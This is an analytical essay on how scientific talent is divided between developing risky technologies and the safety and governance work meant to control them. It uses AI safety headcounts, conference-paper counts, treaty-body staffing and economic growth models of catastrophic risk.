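# How societies divide scientific talent between developing and governing risky technologies

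## Development, safety research and governance as uses of talent

Some technologies can kill very large numbers of people through accident, misuse or war. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs. Biology produces vaccines but could also let someone make a pathogen that spreads more easily than anything in nature. Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think it may lead to systems that nobody can control. In all these fields, the scientists and engineers who can advance the technology are mostly the same people who could study what might go wrong, design protections or work for the regulator, and they cannot do all of this at once. How a society divides them depends partly on policy and partly on thousands of separate decisions about jobs, grants and degrees.

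Development work, also called capability research in AI, is research and engineering that makes a technology more powerful, cheaper or more widely usable. Safety research is technical work meant to make a technology less likely to cause serious harm. Governance work includes assessing risks, writing and enforcing rules, conducting inspections, verifying compliance with agreements and advising decision-makers. Risk work means safety research and governance work combined.

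In nuclear power, an engineer who designs a reactor core that gets more electricity from the same fuel does development work. An engineer who designs a cooling system that keeps running when the plant loses all power does safety research, and the inspector who decides whether the plant may open does governance work. In biology, a scientist who finds a cheaper way to synthesise DNA is developing the technology. Because a customer might order pieces of a dangerous pathogen online, another biologist builds software to screen orders, and a civil servant with a biology degree writes the rule that requires sellers to use it. In AI, development workers train stronger models, especially at frontier labs, the companies with the most capable models. Safety researchers look for ways to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions, which the field calls alignment. Governance workers include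 the officials who decide what tests a lab must run before releasing a model.

Many jobs do not fit neatly into one of these categories. A reactor physicist who models accidents, for example, calculates how fast the fuel heats up once the coolant stops flowing. A regulator that employs the physicist may use the result to order the reactor to run at lower power, while a manufacturer may learn from the same calculation that the old safety margin was larger than necessary and raise the power.

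A more famous case is gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that many virologists think these experiments help us prepare for pandemics, while critics, including some microbiologists, doubt that the knowledge is worth the risk. Contributors to Think Global Health reviewed about seven thousand papers in which scientists had added or removed a function. They describe the method as a technique that is fundamental to much of medicine but dangerous when someone applies it carelessly to a highly virulent pathogen. A count that classed all these scientists as developers, or all of them as safety researchers, would be badly wrong.

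Some AI companies combine development with safety research. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Readers cannot tell from the company's name what a particular researcher there works on day to day.

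Classifying each task by its purpose is more sensible than classifying people by job title or employer. Someone who spends three days of a five-day week on accident prevention then counts as 0.6 of a full-time equivalent, which is one person's full working time over a year. A task's effect can still differ from its purpose, because safety research sometimes speeds up development by accident (a spillover).

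### Why talent is a separate question from money

A parliament can double a safety budget in one vote, but it takes years to train more people who understand how a reactor core melts. Few people have such skills, and newcomers usually learn them from the same senior specialists whom everyone else is trying to hire. Much of the knowledge of what can go wrong also comes from building the technology. Someone who has trained large AI models has seen them fail in ways that an outsider would not think to test for.

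Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what new AI models can do and what risks they pose. METR now offers salaries of up to $503,000 and has a staff of 35. Barnes wants a team many times that size, and she says METR can raise the money but cannot find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Business Insider. The funder Coefficient Giving describes a similar shortage in its post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It says dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars to AI safety and governance within several years, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can judge where it should go.

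Both of these are employers, and when employers say they cannot find staff, they always mean staff of a certain standard at a certain wage. Their difficulty is decent evidence that money takes time to produce specialists, but not that money has stopped mattering. In China, money is scarcer than willing people. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes ambitious graduates in Beijing who would gladly work on AI safety full-time but find only an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of posts. Independent safety work there has almost no funding, which the article attributes largely to charity rules that make it hard for private donors to fund independent organisations. The willing graduates take other jobs. Safety work needs both money and talent, so it is worth finding out which is missing before spending anything.

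### Stock and flow

At any moment a field has a stock of specialists, the people already able to do the work. It also has a yearly flow of entrants. For risk work the bookkeeping is simple:

next year's stock = this year's stock − people who leave the field + new entrants + net transfers from development work

Risk work can grow faster by recruiting established specialists than by training newcomers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a field has 10,000 specialists, of whom 500 do risk work. Each year 5% of each group leaves and 500 newcomers arrive, of whom 25 choose risk work, so both groups stay the same size. If a programme persuades half the newcomers, 250 a year, to choose risk work instead, there will be 725 risk workers after one year, about 1,520 after five and about 2,310 after ten, which is still less than a quarter of the field. If 1,000 established developers moved to risk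 work instead, there would be 1,500 risk workers immediately. The example also overstates how quickly the programme would work, because it assumes that newcomers arrive fully trained. If the programme recruits students who need six years to qualify, it adds no risk workers for the first six years.

Moving people out of development also has drawbacks. A reactor designer needs time to become a good inspector, and when a developer leaves, the employer may hire a replacement, in which case development slows by less than one person's work.

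Whether to recruit experienced people or train new ones depends largely on how much time is left to address the danger. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asks listeners with established careers to switch to AI safety now, because she thinks humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If there is that little time, a doctoral programme that opens this year will produce no graduates soon enough, and only people who are already trained can help. Rodriguez grants that there may be more time. If there are twenty years, universities matter a great deal, and neglecting them now would be a mistake.

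Societies have a number of levers on all this:

- Pay works on newcomers and established people alike.
- Training, such as doctoral places and fellowships, works on the flow.
- Grants can do either, depending on whether they support a student or persuade a professor to change subject.
- A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a budget, a staff or a stock of computing power for risk work. It guarantees that the posts exist, and someone still has to fill them.
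- Institutional design settles whether developers and regulators sit in the same organisation, and who can overrule whom.
- Professional norms affect which work colleagues admire and which they refuse to touch.
- Stopping a programme releases a whole stock of specialists in one go, though where they go next is another matter.

Scientists respond at least to bans and to money. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews many attempts to suppress technologies, from margarine to encryption, and finds that bans suppress research on a technology more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that want to obey the law and keep their funding and prestige. Criminals don't have these concerns, so the prohibition of recreational drugs left production and use widespread but drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. A ban meant to move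 talent away from a risky technology can therefore also drive out the people who would have studied its harms.

### Differential technological development

Moving people from building risky technologies to protecting against them is worthwhile only if it matters which technologies arrive first. The idea that it does is usually called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, which *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes and comments on at length.

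Bostrom argues that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be the end of humanity. People can still affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. So Bostrom recommends "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", giving priority to those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen thinks this gives up on bans too easily, since people are right to lock their front doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar.

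Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for policymakers in *Differential technology development*. They distinguish four types of technology. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a coal-fired power station, modify a risky technology so that it does less harm. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the danger without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide much the same benefit at less risk.

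These categories call for different people. Modifying a reactor or an AI model requires detailed knowledge of how it works, so safety technologies compete with development for the same specialists. People who never worked on the dangerous technology can develop a vaccine or a solar panel. Governance work doesn't fit any of the four categories very well, although Sandbrink and colleagues see some merit in defining technology broadly enough to include the design of institutions.

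The proposal in *Differential technology development* requires that someone can foresee or identify what a technology will do and that someone can change its timing. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. Its claim has since become more modest. The original abstract called the approach a "principle" of responsible innovation, while the late 2023 revision offers it as one lens among others. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, dropped the old name.

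There is some reason to think timing matters as much as they say. From the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, notes that the armed forces resented the locks and took years to put them to use, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He thinks safety features that arrive late often turn out to be useless.

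Delay also helps, and a simple model shows how its effect compares with that of adding safety researchers. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is mainly about how societies learn whether a technology is dangerous, but it sketches an extension in which the technology can pass from a bad state to a good one at a rate λ, as people develop safeguards and institutions. In that extension λ falls, or at best stays level, as the technology spreads, because harms are harder to mitigate at large scale. In the simplest case λ is constant, and the chance that the technology is still in the bad state after T years is e^(−λT). With λ at 0.1 a year, that chance is 61% after five years and 37% after ten. If twice as many safety researchers could double λ, the chance would fall to 37% in five years, so doubling the staff would do as much as doubling the time. This is the favourable case, because in practice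 twice as many people will rarely make twice as much progress.

### Whether anyone can tell in advance

The main objection is that nobody can tell early on which technologies will protect us. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic statement of this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes his dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. People could still steer a technology while it is young, but they do not know where it leads, and by the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change.

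Nielsen lists technologies that are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which favours protective technologies, raises the related worry that a leading power that expects its rivals to acquire the same defences might attack before they do.) The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack deters war but also threatens millions of people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it if the victims do not. Nielsen is most bothered that well-informed people disagree about whether the same technology is defensive or offensive, and each side thinks the answer is obvious.

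Bostrom's paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would regard work on superintelligence as protective. But *Differential technological development*, a modelling exercise based on survey answers, found that faster progress in AI could easily lower the total risk of extreme catastrophe, though different guesses about a few very uncertain parameters could reverse that result.

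Sandberg replies that foresight often fails but sometimes works. For example, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. But he considers solar power fairly obviously good on the whole, and a new long-lived poison fairly obviously bad. He thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one before anybody had built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can watch what happens. Nielsen agrees about present technologies such as aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials, whose effects are clear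 enough, but he has doubts about predicting the long-run effects of new ones.

That seems a good answer for narrow protective work. Screening DNA orders, for example, is clearly a sensible use of a biologist's time, even without a theory of the future. The answer is much weaker for AI as a whole, and Sandberg himself says the approach suits general-purpose technologies less well.

He also argues that protective projects do not need everyone's agreement, because one willing funder is enough. If twenty funders each have an even chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that all of them reject it is about one in a million. This is true, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of the twenty has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 64%.

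Sorting technologies correctly may not be enough either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences while governments regulate AI lightly, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. It accepts that defences could avert some of the risks, which is still a reason to build them.

Nielsen advises using independent evaluators from different backgrounds to keep checking whether a line of work still reduces risk. These checks are also governance work, and they require people who understand the technology well enough to build it.

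## How many people work on each side

In 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide worked on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. This is probably the best public estimate, although much of it rests on one person's guesses about how many people work where. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful count of the people who make AI more capable, so any estimate of how AI talent is divided has to rely on several partial counts that measure different things.

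### Counting the AI safety field

The 2025 count covers organisations found through Google and Gemini Deep Research, a tool in which an AI model searches the web and writes a report. Its compiler checked each organisation's website, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then estimated its headcount by intuition. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, the compiler guessed the fraction. The technical list had 70 entries, from the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, to researchers working alone. The non-technical list had 45, the largest being the European Union's AI Office, also with 50 people.

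Readers soon found both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, a small non-profit, was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed with 10 people but had about 18, according to someone who worked there, and many Chinese groups were missing. The total barely changed in a corrected version, which counted 604 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

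More seriously, a list of safety organisations leaves out people who do safety research elsewhere. It misses, for example, a professor who studies how to make language models more honest in a department not known for AI safety, and a researcher who splits the week between safety and ordinary AI research. One reader noticed that the new count had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true 2025 figure was probably 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

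Some of the increase in that correction came from a change of method, so it should be treated with caution. An earlier count, from 2022, was based on the assumption that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 count used each organisation's current staff number for every year since its founding, which put 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The compiler agrees that this figure is probably too high.

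The same shortcut makes the field's growth hard to measure. A curve fitted to the yearly figures shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, which is probably too low because the early figures are too high. Comparing the original 2022 estimate (300 technical and 100 non-technical) with the 2025 one gives growth of 26% a year for technical staff and 71% for non-technical staff, but some of that increase comes from finding organisations that the first count missed.

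The field has probably grown since 2025. An April 2026 overview of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025. But these fellowships are temporary training posts, and the field has far too few senior researchers to supervise so many beginners.

### Counting papers

Another approach is to count research papers, which at least are public. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). But in *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked at many of the same conferences and put safety at about 12% of papers in 2025.

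Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and Chalkidis and Søgaard asked whether it addresses addiction to chatbots and the loss of human skills. Neither pair was trying to measure talent. Each defined safety to suit its own question, and those definitions explain most of the difference.

Silva and Oduro had a language model read each paper's title and abstract and classify the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of human control. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally go under ethics, and a paper on making an image classifier less error-prone would go under reliability. A second pass removed almost a third of the candidate safety papers because safety was only a side issue in them.

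Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", and for terms describing particular problems such as toxic language, unfairness and misinformation. They replaced some ambiguous terms with more specific ones, but there were too many papers to check the results by hand. Some matches may have had nothing to do with danger, because "risk" is also a statistical term for a model's expected error. They say they care more about the general trend than the precise numbers.

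Broadening the definition of safety research to include work on discrimination and similar harms is enough to double its share of papers. Silva and Oduro also found 1,213 ethics papers in 2025. Adding these to the safety papers gives 12.4% of all papers, almost exactly what Chalkidis and Søgaard found. The match is partly luck, since the two broader categories cover slightly different topics.

How safety research is defined also affects how fast it appears to be growing. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that it rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. In Silva and Oduro's narrower count, its share more than quadrupled, from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. The broader category started out large because it includes fairness and toxic language, which researchers were already studying before ChatGPT.

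Two counts that seem to agree may still cover different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected papers using 114 safety keywords and then a language model. They found that 2,874 of 102,329 papers, or 2.8%, were purely about safety. Silva and Oduro's share for the whole period is similar, at 3.1%. But Silva and Oduro also compared the two classifications on papers that appeared in both, and found that only 27% of those Roytburg and Miller called safety were safety papers under the narrower definition. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning.

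Silva and Oduro's count is the more useful one for measuring how talent is divided between developing AI and preventing catastrophes, but its second pass is a weak point. When another language model repeated that pass, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. This figure overstates their consistency, because about three-quarters of the papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Without the second pass, safety's share in 2025 would be about 8%.

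Even this narrow category includes a lot of work that developers would want if they had no concern for safety. About 35% of the safety papers were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 18% were on training models to behave as intended, which also makes them better products. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with deception by AI systems, control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. This count overstates the neglect because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears.

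Published papers are also a poor guide to how many people work in a field. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written about safety but not ethics, and only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the collection. Many of the rest may be students who helped with one project and moved on, or developers who took an interest in safety for a few months. These figures are reasonably consistent with a field of several hundred full-time researchers and thousands of occasional contributors.

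### Safety staff at the frontier labs

The frontier labs could settle part of the question by publishing their own staffing numbers. When the columnist Parmy Olson wanted to compare their staffing with their promises, they declined to give figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

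Glass.ai used LinkedIn, company websites and news articles to identify 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. It interpreted safety generously, including computer security and protecting users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay people to report flaws.

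OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low but still would not provide better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the real number, because all its key teams do safety work. The 2025 field count had put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Anthropic was growing fast, which may explain some of the difference, but the wider definition of safety staff probably accounts for much of it.

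The 373 safety workers are about 3.4% of the four companies' 11,000 employees. There are about 28 other employees for every safety worker, but they include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as developers. If only half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the safety share of technical staff would be 6.8%. If Glass.ai had also missed half the safety workers, the share would be 13.6%. Neither assumption is based on data, but the public figures don't rule them out.

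Olson calls the staffing a disturbing imbalance. She is probably right that far more people at these companies work on making models more powerful than on making them safe. We can't tell from her figures whether it is seven times as many or thirty times as many.

### The missing count of developers

Published ratios of AI developers to safety researchers rest on rough estimates, and the estimate for developers is usually the rougher of the two. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, but those totals do not show how many employees work on improving its models. Counting conference authors is no more reliable, because they include people who use AI to read medical scans or who prove theorems about learning, while many developers at the labs publish little.

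*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) uses more promising methods. It estimates from LinkedIn profiles how many people at IT consultancies could do technical machine-learning research, then checks what consultancies can do with a work trial lasting several days. Its purpose is to find people who might be recruited into safety work, so it doesn't count those who already develop frontier models. But researchers could use similar methods at the labs, and a practical test is better evidence of skill than a job title.

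Comparisons of growth have the same weakness. Some people argue that safety is falling behind by comparing the number of machine-learning papers, which has roughly doubled every two years (41% a year), with the number of technical safety staff, which has grown by 21% a year. The 21% also comes from the curve with inflated early figures. When Silva and Oduro counted papers for both, safety was growing much faster than the conferences as a whole.

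### The international treaty bodies

Staff are easier to count where governments have set up an organisation to oversee a dangerous technology, because the organisation has a payroll and an official budget. The figures below are round numbers for the mid-2020s.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and nearly 190 countries belong to it. Its Implementation Support Unit has four posts, three from its creation in 2006 and a fourth that countries agreed to add in 2022. The convention costs around $2 million a year, including its meetings, and it has no inspectors.

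The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and has verified the destruction of declared stockpiles. It has about 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year. The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has roughly 900 staff and a regular budget of around €150 million.

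The difference in staff numbers comes from inspections and has little to do with how dangerous the weapons are. Governments gave the nuclear and chemical bodies the job of inspecting, which takes a lot of people, but never agreed on a system of inspections for biological weapons. A support unit of four can organise meetings and collect countries' reports, but it could not check whether the reports are true.

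By headcount, the AI safety field of 2025 was larger than the nuclear safeguards department, but the two figures cover different kinds of workers, so they do not show that the world takes AI more seriously. The AI figure includes academics, campaigners and company employees, while the nuclear figure leaves out the many thousands of national regulators and reactor safety engineers. A fair comparison would include all of these people, or only international inspectors, of whom AI has none.

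### What a headcount leaves out

Headcounts also don't measure authority. A nuclear inspector can demand access to a site under an agreement the country has signed, while a safety researcher at an AI company may only be able to write a memo. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Within a year, as Olson recounts, the company had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left. A headcount taken a month before the end would have included the whole team without showing that it was in trouble.

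Ten researchers do not necessarily achieve more than one. The Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone. Google DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which helped win its chief executive a Nobel Prize, came largely from a core team of about a dozen in a workforce of about 4,000. These are famous successes, though, and plenty of small teams achieve nothing. The examples give no reason to think that 600 technical safety researchers are enough, but they are a reason to ask who those researchers are and what they work on.

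Developers who do some safety work are the hardest people to count. If 2,000 developers each spent a tenth of their time looking for ways their models could cause serious harm, they would add 200 full-time equivalents, equal to a third of the whole technical field in the 2025 count. A list of safety staff would omit all of them. Such a list can also overstate the amount of safety work, because someone on a safety team may spend most of the week making a chatbot more pleasant to use. Anthropic may well be right that outsiders overlook much of its safety work, but nobody outside the company can check this until it publishes its own figures.

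## How large a share the risks should get

A field should keep moving people into risk work until one more person there would do no more good than in development. An invented example shows how this rule can set the number of risk researchers. A field has 1,000 researchers, and S of them do risk work this year. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.10/√(1 + S/50), which is 10% if nobody does risk work and falls by less with each person added. A catastrophe would destroy 27,000 researcher-years of output, or everything the field produces in 27 years. Each risk researcher means one researcher-year less of development work.

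The expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost, so the field wants to minimise:

total cost = 2,700/√(1 + S/50) + S

One more risk researcher reduces the expected loss by 27/(1 + S/50)^(3/2) and costs 1. The reduction equals the cost when (1 + S/50)^(3/2) = 27, so 1 + S/50 = 9 and S = 400. The chance of a catastrophe is then 3.3%, and the total cost is 900 + 400 = 1,300, compared with 2,700 with no risk work. If all 1,000 people did risk work, the chance would fall only to 2.2%, and the total cost would rise to about 1,590 because nobody would be left to develop anything.

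Suppose the 1,000 researchers work for a firm that would bear only 8,000 of the 27,000 cost, because most of the victims would be strangers and a bankrupt firm can't compensate them. One more risk researcher is then worth 8/(1 + S/50)^(3/2) to the firm, so it stops at 150 of them. A firm that would bear only 1,000 of the cost hires no risk researchers, since even the first would only break even.

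| Cost the decision-maker bears | Risk researchers | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 400 | 3.3% | 1,300 |
| 8,000 | 150 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 2,700 |

Both firms judge the danger correctly, using the same formula as everyone else, and choose what is best for themselves. A government could make them liable for the whole loss, but this works badly when the loss is larger than the firm's worth. It could also pay part of the cost of each risk researcher. To raise their number to 400, it would have to pay about 70% of the cost for the firm that bears 8,000 and 96% for the firm that bears 1,000.

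### The growth models

How bad a catastrophe would be depends on how much people value staying alive compared with having more to spend, and this changes as they get richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of long-run growth that includes this tradeoff, in which researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. The best division between the two depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with a number usually called γ.

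When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich the person already is. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and satisfaction approaches an upper limit. Suppose γ is 2, and let consumption equal 1 when life is only just worth living. A person whose consumption is 5 values an extra year of life at four years of consumption, while a person whose consumption is 10 values it at nine. Extra consumption adds less to the richer person's satisfaction, so they would give up more of it for another year of life. A society that gets richer should therefore shift researchers towards saving lives, even if this slows the growth of consumption.

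*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) cites evidence that rich countries have been putting more resources into health and safety for decades. Health research has taken a growing share of all research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these are only correlations, and health is a poor guide to catastrophes, because someone who pays for a cancer drug gets the benefit, while preventing a pandemic benefits eight billion people, whoever pays for it.

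Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the same idea to human extinction in a paper he drafted in 2019 and released in 2020. In his model, scientists work either on raising consumption or on safety technology. The yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls as safety technology accumulates. People are at first too poor to give up much consumption, so the risk rises. Later they are rich enough to put far more scientists on safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found that pollution follows one, worsening as a country industrialises and then improving.

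Faster growth brings forward both the dangerous years and the safe ones. Aschenbrenner, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), argues that it lowers the total risk because people become rich enough to care about safety sooner. But he accepts in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if consumption adds a lot to the risk and new ideas quickly become harder to find.

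The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption when it should tie it to technology, as Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*. The difference matters because if risk came from consumption, people could in principle make themselves safe by consuming less, but consuming less would not erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, changed the model so that risk depends on technology. They also dropped the division of scientists. A planner now chooses what share x of potential output people consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky method of production or by paying for pandemic detection. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is:

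δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how strongly technology adds to the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. The model requires β to be larger than α, so the risk would fall if people spent all the gains from new technology on safety. Even under the best policy, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

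In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology advances by 2% a year and the present risk is 0.1% a year. The best policy is to sacrifice nothing until about 2050. After that, the share of potential output that people consume shrinks, eventually by 1.2% a year, so it halves roughly every 58 years. People still get richer because technology grows faster than the share shrinks. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today, of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever.

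So the right share for safety is zero now and nearly everything in the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the zero is unappealing. It comes from the form they chose for the risk formula, in which the first sacrifice for safety is not much more effective than later ones. If the first safety measures were extremely effective, it would be worth starting immediately.

A simple example illustrates their case for faster growth. Suppose society has to pass through a stage of technology with a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total chance is about 18%. If faster progress cuts it to ten years, the total is just under 10%. In their own simulation, though, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

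The argument holds only if protections speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protections improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration eliminates humanity's chance of survival. Differential technological development is meant to prevent this situation, so their result is no reason to put every additional scientist on development.

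It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever someone does it, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If doing many at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another, speed increases the risk from development. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), still finds that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took this to mean that executives can outrun risk. But according to one of the passages it quotes, the safest rate can be finite, so it's possible to grow too fast.

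### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP a country should spend over the next decade to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. His main calculation counts only people alive today. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to fight a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

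The best share of GDP, s, satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for the average American. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying both by the value of life gives 1.8%, so Jones suggests spending at least about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

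In the full model, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half the removable part. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

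These figures, from a March 2025 draft, look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000 and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost counted, the best amount in his main case is zero, and 15.8% is the best amount for a risk of 10% rather than 1%.

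The same correction applies to his other results for a ten-year period, which hold for risks ten times as large as the draft states:

| Inputs, after the correction | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, half of it removable | 15.8% |
| Risk of 5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 20% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
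| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

With the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a decade should therefore agree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose simulation uses the same risk and finds that no sacrifice is optimal yet. But in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still justify spending several per cent of GDP. When the paper became a book chapter, Jones kept the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases.

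A zero in these models doesn't mean that a country should have no safety researchers. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for nearly a million researchers, compared with about 1,100 people in the whole AI safety field in 2025. Hiring the first few thousand could be an excellent investment even if hiring a million would be a waste. Specialists also take years to train, so a country couldn't hire a million soon.

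Jones thinks AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax could pay for the subsidy in the invented example.

### How a race lowers the share

In the growth models, a single careful planner makes the decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the fall in risk on Aschenbrenner's curve may never happen if people fail to coordinate. Readers of his early draft made a similar point in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

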